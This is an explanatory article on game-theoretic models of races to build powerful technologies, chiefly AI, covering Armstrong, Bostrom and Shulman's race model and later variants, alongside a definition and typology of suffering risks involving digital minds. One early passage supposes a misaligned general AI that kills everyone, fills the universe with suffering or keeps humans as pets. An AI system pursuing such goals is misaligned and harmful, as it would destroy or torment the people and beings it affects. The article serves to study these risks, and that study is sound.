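# Game-theoretic models of races and coordination over technologies that could cause large-scale suffering

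## Suffering risks and the basic games used to model races

In a technology race, several actors, usually states or companies, each try to be first to build or deploy the same powerful technology. Researchers usually analyze these races with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most formal models of races describe how competition erodes precautions against an accident that would cause human extinction. A smaller literature covers disasters in which the technology leaves enormous numbers of beings in misery, a danger known as a suffering risk, or s-risk.

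### What counts as a suffering risk

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) gives the standard definition of suffering risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering, which is the probability-weighted average of suffering across all the ways the future might go. This average includes only suffering that intelligent life from Earth might have some control over, so it excludes suffering in a galaxy nobody can reach.

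*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) instead uses an absolute test, under which the suffering must exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming fails this test, although *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) puts the number of land animals killed for meat in 2020 at about 70 billion. If humanity never leaves Earth, expected future suffering is small by cosmic standards, so something the size of factory farming might pass Althaus and Gloor's test while failing Baumann's. The scenarios below would pass both.

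Suffering risks threaten to fill lives with suffering rather than end them, as extinction would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers both, because it includes anything that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor objected to grouping the two together, giving the counterexample of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. With only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, the future's potential is nearly intact, yet the amount of misery far exceeds anything in history.

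A future can contain extinction, vast suffering, both or neither. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, gives an example of each, all involving an artificial general intelligence whose goals differ from those of its makers. It might simply kill everyone. It might fill the universe with severe suffering. It might kill everyone and then simulate many suffering alien civilizations, or it might keep humans as pets, which would stunt humanity without causing immense suffering. The distinction matters in practice because a measure that reduces one risk can increase the other. Althaus and Gloor give the example of disaster shelters, which make survival more likely but could also lead to a rebuilt world with worse values and fiercer arms races than today's.

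### Incidental, agential and natural suffering risks

Baumann sorts suffering risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental suffering is a side effect of the most efficient way to reach some goal, when whoever pursues the goal either does not care or is unwilling to make the sacrifices a kinder method would require. The technology most often discussed is the digital mind, a computer system capable of subjective experience. A future economy might use such minds as labor, much as slaveholders used people, mostly without intending their suffering. Simulations might also contain such minds. DiGiovanni imagines a civilization that tries to predict what other civilizations are like by simulating the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals really suffer. Removing the suffering would take effort and make the simulation less accurate.

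DiGiovanni argues that the danger from digital labor depends largely on how easily designers can build minds that do the same work without suffering. If this is easy, such suffering is unlikely by default. If it is hard, some actors will lack a strong enough reason to make the effort, and a race gives them another reason not to.

Nobody knows whether digital minds will ever exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were 90 percent that such minds are possible in principle, 20 percent that someone creates one by 2030 and 65 percent by 2100. The experts disagreed on whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly toward good. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already take the idea seriously. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports a broader survey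 of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, which found median estimates of 25 to 30 percent for subjective experience in AI by 2034. Selection therefore probably doesn't fully explain the high estimates, although neither group has special access to the answer. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, called AI that can suffer "the 0.0001% case", but thought that in that case the suffering might immediately exceed all factory farming by many orders of magnitude.

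Evidence about whether existing AI systems are conscious is thin. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 206 indicators under 13 views of consciousness. They found that the evidence weighed against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. Models have changed considerably since 2024. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) calls digital minds "for now, largely hypothetical" but estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, so the figures are not estimates of how many would feel anything. In the unlikely scenarios with the largest populations, the digital minds are mainly participants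 in simulations and replacements for office workers, the two uses that worry DiGiovanni.

Agential suffering risks involve deliberate harm. The technology here is any system powerful enough to carry out cruelty or threats on a huge scale, most plausibly advanced AI. Baumann lists sadism, hatred of an outgroup and vengeance among the motives. Threats fit the class less neatly because the threatener may want only a concession and have no desire for suffering; the harm comes when the target refuses and the threatener follows through. One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts to draw threats away from its other values. DiGiovanni adds the near miss, in which an AI that almost has the intended values produces suffering that an indifferent one would not. Cruel rulers and wars provide many precedents for the motives, but the scale is speculative, as is the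 assumption that someone with such motives gains lasting control of the technology. DiGiovanni thinks any given agent is unlikely to have the creation of suffering as a goal, but notes that sadism tends to go together with manipulativeness, so people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at gaining power.

Natural suffering risks are those that arise without any agent causing them. Wild animals on Earth suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and the same might be true of animals on many other planets. If humans deliberately spread wildlife to other planets, for instance by terraforming them (making them habitable), the resulting suffering would be classed as incidental because it would be a side effect of a human project. Baumann finds natural risks less worrying than the other kinds, because nobody has observed alien life and there is little reason to expect a new natural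 source of suffering on that scale.

Baumann calls all of these examples informed guesses, and DiGiovanni concedes that the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni's case for still giving them priority rests on three premises: we can influence the long-term future and should try to; reducing intense suffering is among the most important goals in doing so; and the best way to reduce it is to steer away from the very worst outcomes, which may be far worse than a typical future. Critics doubt that anyone can foresee which present actions help in the long run. Someone who values future happiness highly may also prefer to work on preventing extinction.

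Althaus and Gloor respond to the charge of speculation by arguing that many separate paths lead to vast suffering, so at least one may be fairly likely even if none is likely on its own. Ten independent scenarios at 1 percent each give nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one happens. But several of the scenarios share a precondition, such as digital minds being able to suffer, and none of those can happen if it is false. The argument also requires that the individual probabilities not be tiny, since ten scenarios at one in a billion each give only a one in a hundred million chance. It is therefore a good reason not to dismiss all the scenarios because one sounds far-fetched, but it doesn't establish how likely vast suffering is.

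### Three games for two states

In game theory, a game has players, who make choices, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes by each player's preferences. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

Suppose two states, A and B, have each built a system that could run much of an economy on millions of digital workers. Neither has finished testing its system. Each must decide whether to deploy now or wait for the tests, without seeing the other's decision. In the tables below, payoffs range from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

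In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that deploys alone wins a lasting lead, and a state that waits alone falls badly behind.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A deploys | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by deploying and 2 by waiting. If B deploys, A gets 1 by deploying and 0 by waiting. Deploying is A's dominant choice because it is better whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In the only equilibrium, both deploy and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both waited. A bare promise to wait doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-theoretic safety scenarios, has a similar case about autonomous weapons. A defense minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival honors a limit, but if both accelerate, they end up in a costly and dangerous arms race.

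The Stag Hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each state now believes an untested system would damage it at home, enough that leading alone would be worth less to it than waiting together.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A deploys | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A now does best to wait too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B deploys, A still does best to deploy, getting 1 instead of 0. So there are two equilibria in which neither state randomizes, one where both wait and one where both deploy. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each state chooses at random. To find it, let q be the probability that B waits. Waiting gives A an average of 3q, and deploying gives 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. The two are equal when q is one half. With these payoffs, A should wait if it thinks B is more likely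 to wait than deploy, and deploy if it thinks the opposite. The obstacle to both waiting is mistrust, since neither state gains by deploying if it knows the other will wait.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. In a race modeled as Chicken, both states get their worst outcome if both deploy, perhaps because two untested systems would wreck both economies.

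| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A deploys | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A wants to do the opposite of whatever B does. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, exactly one state deploys, and each state prefers the equilibrium where it is the one deploying. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If B waits with probability q, A's average payoff is q + 1 from waiting and 3q from deploying. These are equal when q is 1/2, so each state deploys half the time, and both deploy, causing the wreck, in a quarter of cases. If the wreck gives each state a payoff of −10 instead of 0, each deploys with probability 1/12, and both deploy in 1 case out of 144. States hold back because the wreck is terrible for them, and they would not have this reason if it were terrible only for someone else.

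Researchers disagree about which of these games a real race resembles. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is closer to a Stag Hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, because the technology endangers the survival of the state that builds it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that racing is dominant under some payoffs and not others. That seems right, but the disagreement is mostly about what the payoffs are, especially how much of the danger falls on the racers. The same question arises in more detailed models, in which each racer picks a level of safety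 anywhere between none and complete.

In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players get 2 each if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely. Acting unsafely is dominant, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it also leaves both players better off, a structure game theorists call Deadlock. Individual and joint interests conflict only over the whole race, where unsafe players run a growing risk of losing everything. Two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety has the higher expected payoff once the risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13 percent. This risk falls on the players themselves. If the harm fell on other people instead, the game would again be Deadlock, and the players would have nothing to negotiate about.

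### Players and moral patients

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to someone who did not take part in the decision that caused it. The digital workers in the example have no part in the decision to deploy, so any suffering it causes them is an externality. If they can suffer, and we assign them a loss of 100 whenever either state deploys, the payoffs and equilibria in the three tables stay the same, because the tables include only what matters to the states. The loss would change the payoffs only if a state cared about it.

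A player is an actor whose choices and payoffs appear in the game. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake, whether or not it is a player. For example, a state is a player but not obviously a moral patient, and a pig on a factory farm is plausibly a moral patient but not a player. Citizens are moral patients with some influence over a player, their state. A digital mind that could bargain on its own behalf would be both a player and a moral patient.

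Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, explains why the gap between the two roles is a moral problem as well as a modeling one. Imposing a risk is harder to justify when the people exposed to it have not consented, and harder still when the person who decides is also the one who benefits. Knutsson compares a driver who speeds to get an injured stranger to the hospital with one who endangers pedestrians in the same way only to heighten somebody's pleasure. A state that deploys early to gain a lead at the workers' expense at least makes the decision, benefits from it and does not ask for the workers' consent.

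The two groups could also differ greatly in size. Caviola and Saad asked their experts to assume that the first digital mind is an AI system created by 2040. The experts expected companies to lead production in the first decade, mostly in a few powerful countries such as the United States and China. By their median estimates, digital minds could within five years have as much total capacity for welfare as a billion humans. If those guesses are roughly right, a few players would make the choices, and almost everyone affected would be a moral patient who is not a player.

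## How racing erodes safety in models built for extinction risk

The states in the three tables above could only deploy or wait. A developer can usually also do something in between, such as running half of the planned tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of a dangerous race, describes several teams competing to build the first true AI, each choosing how much precaution to take. It assumes that the AI would be extremely powerful and could cause a disaster if its makers skimped on precautions. Many later models keep most of this set-up and change one or two assumptions.

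### The original model

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this probability because those teams never finish.

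A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range up to µ, so a larger µ makes capability matter more compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if µ is 10 but nearly always does if µ is 0.1.

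Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is somewhat realistic, since AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out in 2013. All the teams are in the same position, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To test this, we ask whether one team could gain by cutting its safety by a small amount, ε.

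The cut raises the team's score by ε and its chance of winning by about ε/µ. (With two teams, the cut changes the result only if the rival was ahead by less than ε, which has a probability of about ε/µ.) Whoever wins succeeds with probability s. The team's own success is worth 1 and the rival's is worth 1 − e, so winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The gain from the cut is therefore about εse/µ.

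The cost comes from the greater danger of disaster if the team wins. It wins with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes complete precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 both take complete precautions, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains about 0.0067 in expected payoff and loses 0.005, so it makes the cut. Both teams keep cutting until s = 0.75, where a further cut of 0.01 would gain and lose the same amount, 0.005. The risk of disaster is then 25 percent. Because the teams have cut equally, each still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each team acts in its own interest and both end up worse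 off, though here they choose from a range of safety levels instead of two options.

With five teams, s falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. A small cut in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, but the team wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom bears the added risk from its own cut. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

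Lower enmity makes the race safer. With two teams and e = 0.5, the formula gives s = 1.5, which means complete precautions and no risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between rivals, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest steering research toward approaches in which recklessness adds little speed, which amounts to raising µ.

In the same formula, making the disaster worse has exactly the same effect as lowering enmity, provided the teams themselves suffer the extra loss. When e = 1, a rival's success and a disaster are both worth 0. If the disaster is instead worth −1, a rival's success is halfway between disaster and victory, which is worth 1. That is what e = 0.5 means, and in this example the change reduces the risk from 25 percent to zero.

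### Why more information can add danger

In the second version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams and e = 1, each sets its safety level at half its capability. If the rival does this, its score is half its capability, so a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals up to 2ε more capable than the ones it already beat. The rival falls in this band with probability 2ε/µ, so the expected gain is 2εs/µ. A team with capability x wins whenever the rival is less capable, which has probability x/µ, so the expected loss from the cut is εx/µ. The gain and loss are equal when s = x/2. In general, s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

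The winner is now always the more capable team. When µ = 1.5, the better of two random capabilities averages 1, so the winner's safety level averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent, twice what it was when the teams knew nothing about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk because it will probably lose, and its missing precautions can cause a disaster only if it wins. A team with capability 0.3 sets its safety level at only 0.15. The strongest possible team chooses 0.75, the level every team chose without this knowledge, and all weaker teams choose less.

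In the third version, all capabilities are public. If the leader has a capability advantage of ∆ and a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − ∆. It would then win an AI that works with probability s − ∆, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The second team does not try to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − ∆, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is ∆/e. When e = 1, this level equals the leader's advantage. The average advantage is 0.5 when µ = 1.5, but safety cannot exceed 1 even when the advantage does, so the average safety level is slightly below 0.5 and the risk is about 52 percent.

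The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for µ = 1.5:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge depends on the other parameters. At e = 0.5, public knowledge is slightly safer. At e = 1, it becomes much riskier as capability matters more. With two teams and µ = 3, the risk is about 15 percent when knowledge is private and 30 percent when it is public. This is because privately informed teams produce a reckless winner only when both are weak, while publicly informed teams produce one whenever they are close in capability, whether weak or strong. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both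 teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

This also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When teams know only their own capability, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1.3 percent with two teams and about 0.5 percent with five, because the winner among five is very unlikely to be weak.

This is a weak case for withholding information from everyone. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and so make it harder to agree to be more careful. Their result also assumes that the slightest advantage in score decides the race for certain and that only the winner can cause a disaster, both of which are hard to believe of real research.

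### Luck, and losers who can cause disasters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped both assumptions. Their model has two states and the same payoffs, but a higher score only improves a state's odds. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m = 1, 73 percent when m = 10 and more than 99 percent when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

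More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because competitors gain little by cutting precautions when luck decides the outcome. The paper's best historical illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would take, and spending rose sharply. In 1945 the United States tested the bomb, although the physicist Edward Teller and some of his colleagues were still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

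Decisiveness also determines whether public information is safer than private information. In an example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier when decisiveness, m, is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When capabilities are public, states know when they are close, and in a close race with high m, a small cut in precautions changes the odds a great deal. As m falls, both states quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability reacts much less. If it is weak, its rival may be weak too, so it keeps taking risks. At every level of decisiveness, it is at least as safe for states to know no capabilities, including their own, as to know only their own.

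Emery-Xu and colleagues support this with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build up its arsenal. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Accurate public information might have prevented that buildup. Accurate information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed the Americans that they were in a close race and led them to speed up a program they had been neglecting. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are weak evidence for it, because the authors chose them to fit the model and because they mostly show how hard states raced rather than how many precautions they skipped.

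The model can also let the loser contribute to the danger by making overall safety a weighted average of the two teams' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. This could describe a race in which both sides run a series of risky tests. In the earlier example of two teams that know no capabilities, with e = 1, µ = 1.5 and a fully decisive race, weighting both safety levels equally lowers the equilibrium level from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises the risk of disaster from 25 to 62.5 percent. Half of the danger from a team's low safety now arises in cases where that team loses. At e = 1, losing to a successful rival is already as bad for the team as a disaster, so it has no reason to care about that half.

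Luck has a similar role in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries that each choose between racing and observing a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that races lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85 to gain speed, but speed matters less when the technology is more uncertain. For two equally matched countries, racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but only to 54 percent when it is 1. A country that estimates these odds correctly might well decide that 4 percentage points are not worth the danger, which fits the paper's argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

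### Laggards and the option of waiting

In all the models so far, each side makes a single choice. Real developers can also wait until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), models two states that learn over time. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level and decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, at a high risk of disaster, or a weaker version that it understands better, at a low risk. Level 3 means complete mastery and carries no risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1.

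A state at level 1 whose rival is at level 2 can build only a version that it barely understands. If enmity is low, the state waits. If e = 0.9, losing reduces its payoff by 0.9 and a disaster reduces it by 1. Because a disaster is only slightly worse than losing, the state deploys as long as its primitive version has a decent chance of winning. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because at level 2 it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. The risk of disaster can therefore be higher when one state is behind than when the two are tied.

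This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found close races between informed teams the most dangerous. The results differ because a team with a small lead in the older model must cut precautions or lose, while in *Safety Not Guaranteed* two equally advanced states each have a fair chance of reaching a safer version first, and so a reason to wait. A laggard with no real chance of winning, or with little enmity, holds back in this model too, and then catching up adds to the danger. So the model doesn't support a general policy of helping laggards, as Stafford and colleagues caution. They think reducing enmity may be better, since it never raises the risk in their model.

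Their other result is that safety research can make the race more dangerous. In one example with e = 0.3, they vary the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys the most powerful version it can build. If this chance is 21 percent, both states hold off while one is behind, and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. If it is 16 percent, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster works out at about 4 percent in the first case and 17 percent in the second. The danger comes from modest improvements that are just enough to tempt a state to deploy the most powerful version, and making the technology much safer still would bring the risk down again. These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium in each setting, and states that fail to coordinate on it could do worse.

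*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some support for the reckless laggard, since participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. The game's rules may have encouraged this. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which describes the same game, explains that every unsafe choice raises a company's risk of a setback, but only the winner, or both companies in a tie, can suffer one. A player who expects to lose therefore risks nothing by being unsafe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts both states whoever causes it, though they found the same pattern when they made the risk private.

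### Short races, long races and regulation

In another group of models, based on evolutionary game theory, players copy whatever has been paying off for others instead of working out an equilibrium in advance. These models are used to study which behavior spreads. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to companies racing toward supremacy in some field of AI over a number of rounds. Safe companies follow precautions in each round, while unsafe ones skip them and advance faster but run a risk p of a setback that makes them lose everything.

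In a short race, almost all the payoff comes from the final prize, B. Suppose safe companies need W rounds to reach it and unsafe ones are v times as fast. When two safe companies meet, they share the prize, and each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe companies share it sooner but lose it with probability p, so each earns v(1 − p) times as much on average. When an unsafe company meets a safe one, the unsafe company takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, and the safe company gets nothing.

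It follows that companies do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe whenever p is above 1 − 1/v. Safe behavior needs a higher p to spread. In a population split evenly between the two types, a safe company earns B/(4W) per round on average and an unsafe one earns 3v(1 − p) times that, so safety spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe companies are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, companies do better if all are unsafe, and above 78 percent they adopt precautions without regulation. Between the thresholds, they drift into unsafe behavior that leaves them all worse off, so a regulator who enforced precautions would benefit them.

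In a long race the prize is distant, so companies' earnings along the way matter more, as does the chance that someone catches them cutting corners. Han and colleagues found conditions in such races under which safe companies take over even though the group would earn more by taking risks. A policymaker who wanted to raise welfare would then have to encourage risk-taking. The same rule could therefore help in one race and hurt in another, depending on how close the finish is. This is a sensible warning against regulating all races alike, but the welfare calculation counts only what the companies earn. If risk-taking harms anyone else, encouraging it could be bad advice, even if the companies' behavior stays the same.

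The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a similar structure. Once the maximum risk of a setback passes about 13 percent, players do better if they are all safe than if they are all unsafe. But the paper calculates that if players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, unsafe play remains the only equilibrium until the maximum risk reaches about 51 percent. From there to about 92 percent the game is a Stag Hunt, and above 92 percent safe play is the only equilibrium. Both models therefore have a wide range of risk in which players race even though they can see that racing is bad for them.

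### Whether a worse disaster stops the race

Both of these models, and the original one, imply that players who face a bad enough outcome will eventually become careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that this fails once a race is under way. In its preemption model, two players each decide when to deploy, and the first to deploy takes nearly everything. A catastrophe hits both players, whoever causes it.

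In a simplified example, success is worth 10 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other player, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that causes each player a loss of 100. The first to deploy can expect 8 from success and −20 from catastrophe, or −12 in total, while the other player expects −20. Going first is better by 8, and would still be better by 8 if the loss were a million, because both players face the same expected loss whoever deploys first. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments have a negative expected value while the incentive to go first stays the same. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, because they leave the reward for deploying first unchanged.

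The cancellation depends on each player assuming that someone will deploy. In the example, a player who was sure that the other would wait could also wait and get 0 instead of −12. That makes the game a Stag Hunt, and a worse catastrophe gives both players more reason to seek the equilibrium in which they both wait. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon leads to this more hopeful conclusion, but replies that it describes the time before a race begins, when players can still choose restraint. The disagreement is about whether racers can stop once they have started.

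Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms stop at any time. They wrote shortly after Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and they ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm is above the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate that may increase with the distance above the threshold.

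A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but the firms avoid the risk of disaster. In the simplest case, where the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ, keeping pace is better for both when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up by not racing. When λ is below this cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.

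A second, higher cutoff is (1 − g)α. Above it, racing by both firms at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because the danger is great enough that a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. This cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and still faces its rival's. Between the cutoffs, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

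This result helps explain the finding that safety research can backfire. Research that raises the threshold faster favors restraint, because the firms give up less growth by staying below it. Research that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold lowers λ, which can move the firms from restraint back to racing. This second kind of research tempted the states in the model by Stafford and colleagues. In practice, the same research may do both, and it is hard to tell in advance which effect will be larger.

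Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on openness, which in their model never makes restraint harder and sometimes makes it possible. They consider firms that can hide a new capability until they deploy it. A firm that secretly races for a period L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices and starts racing too. If λ is below the lower cutoff, restraint fails however short L is. If λ is between the two cutoffs, restraint can last only when L is short enough, and if λ is above the higher cutoff, restraint can last however long L is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that learns its rival's position can use the knowledge only to decide how reckless to be, because nobody moves again. When firms can respond to each other, each can use the same knowledge to slow down on the condition that the other does. Ongoing competition between a few large developers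 looks more like this second situation, so the case for secrecy seems weak there, at least while the firms can still change course.

None of these newer models overturns the basic finding that competition can push players below the level of safety they would choose together. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also fail. If the firms start out far above the threshold, they lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they go on racing. Even in the middle range, they may race because they expect each other to. Restraint also depends on the disaster ending the firms' own profits. If it harmed others but left those profits intact, a firm that cared only about profit would act as if λ were zero, and race.

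## What changes when the feared outcome is suffering instead of extinction

Racers in these models hold back out of fear for themselves. A future full of suffering might frighten them more than extinction does, or not at all, depending on who would suffer. To show how much this matters, the three variants below change the payoffs in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, using the version in which no team knows any team's capability. The variants are illustrations worked out from that model's assumptions, not published results. All three start with two teams, an enmity e of 1 and a capability range µ of 1.5. With these numbers, the original model gives a safety level of 0.75 and a 25 percent risk of disaster.

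### A disaster that the racers share

Suppose a failed AI would leave everyone alive and in misery, including the teams that raced to build it. Each team considers this worse than extinction, so the disaster is worth −D to it instead of 0. The gain from cutting safety by a small amount ε is still εse/µ, because the disaster is equally bad whoever causes it. But the cut now costs more. If the team wins, it is ε more likely to miss a success worth 1 and get −D instead, so the expected cost is ε(1 + D)/n. Gain and cost are equal when

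s = µ(1 + D)/(en),

with a maximum of 1.

If D is 0.2, the safety level rises from 0.75 to 0.9 and the risk falls from 25 to 10 percent. If D is 1/3, both teams take complete precautions. The threat of suffering can therefore make a race safer than the threat of extinction would, as long as the racers expect to be among the victims.

Emery-Xu and colleagues proved a related result for their own model, in which luck also affects who wins. Expected safety never falls as the average harm from a disaster rises, whatever the states know about capabilities. The model also lets states differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies mind more, by analogy with war, where democracies tend to take more care than autocracies to limit casualties. In the model, a careful state responds to a careless rival by cutting its own precautions, so safety improves less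 when only one side dreads a disaster than when both do.

How much players must fear the outcome before they stop racing depends on how much recklessness improves their chances of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the cost of losing control of the AI, C, is on the same scale as D. For two equally matched countries in a winner-take-all race, with the uncertainty parameter at 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between these values the game is a Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium in which both race and another in which both pause.

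These cutoffs are much higher than the 1/3 that was enough in the variant above, because cutting safety raises a country's chance of winning more in this model. Racing against a rival that pauses cuts a country's safety from 1 to 0.85 and adds 32 percentage points to its chance of winning, while the same cut adds only about 10 points in the variant. When the uncertainty parameter is 0.2 instead of 0.1, so that luck matters more, the two cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

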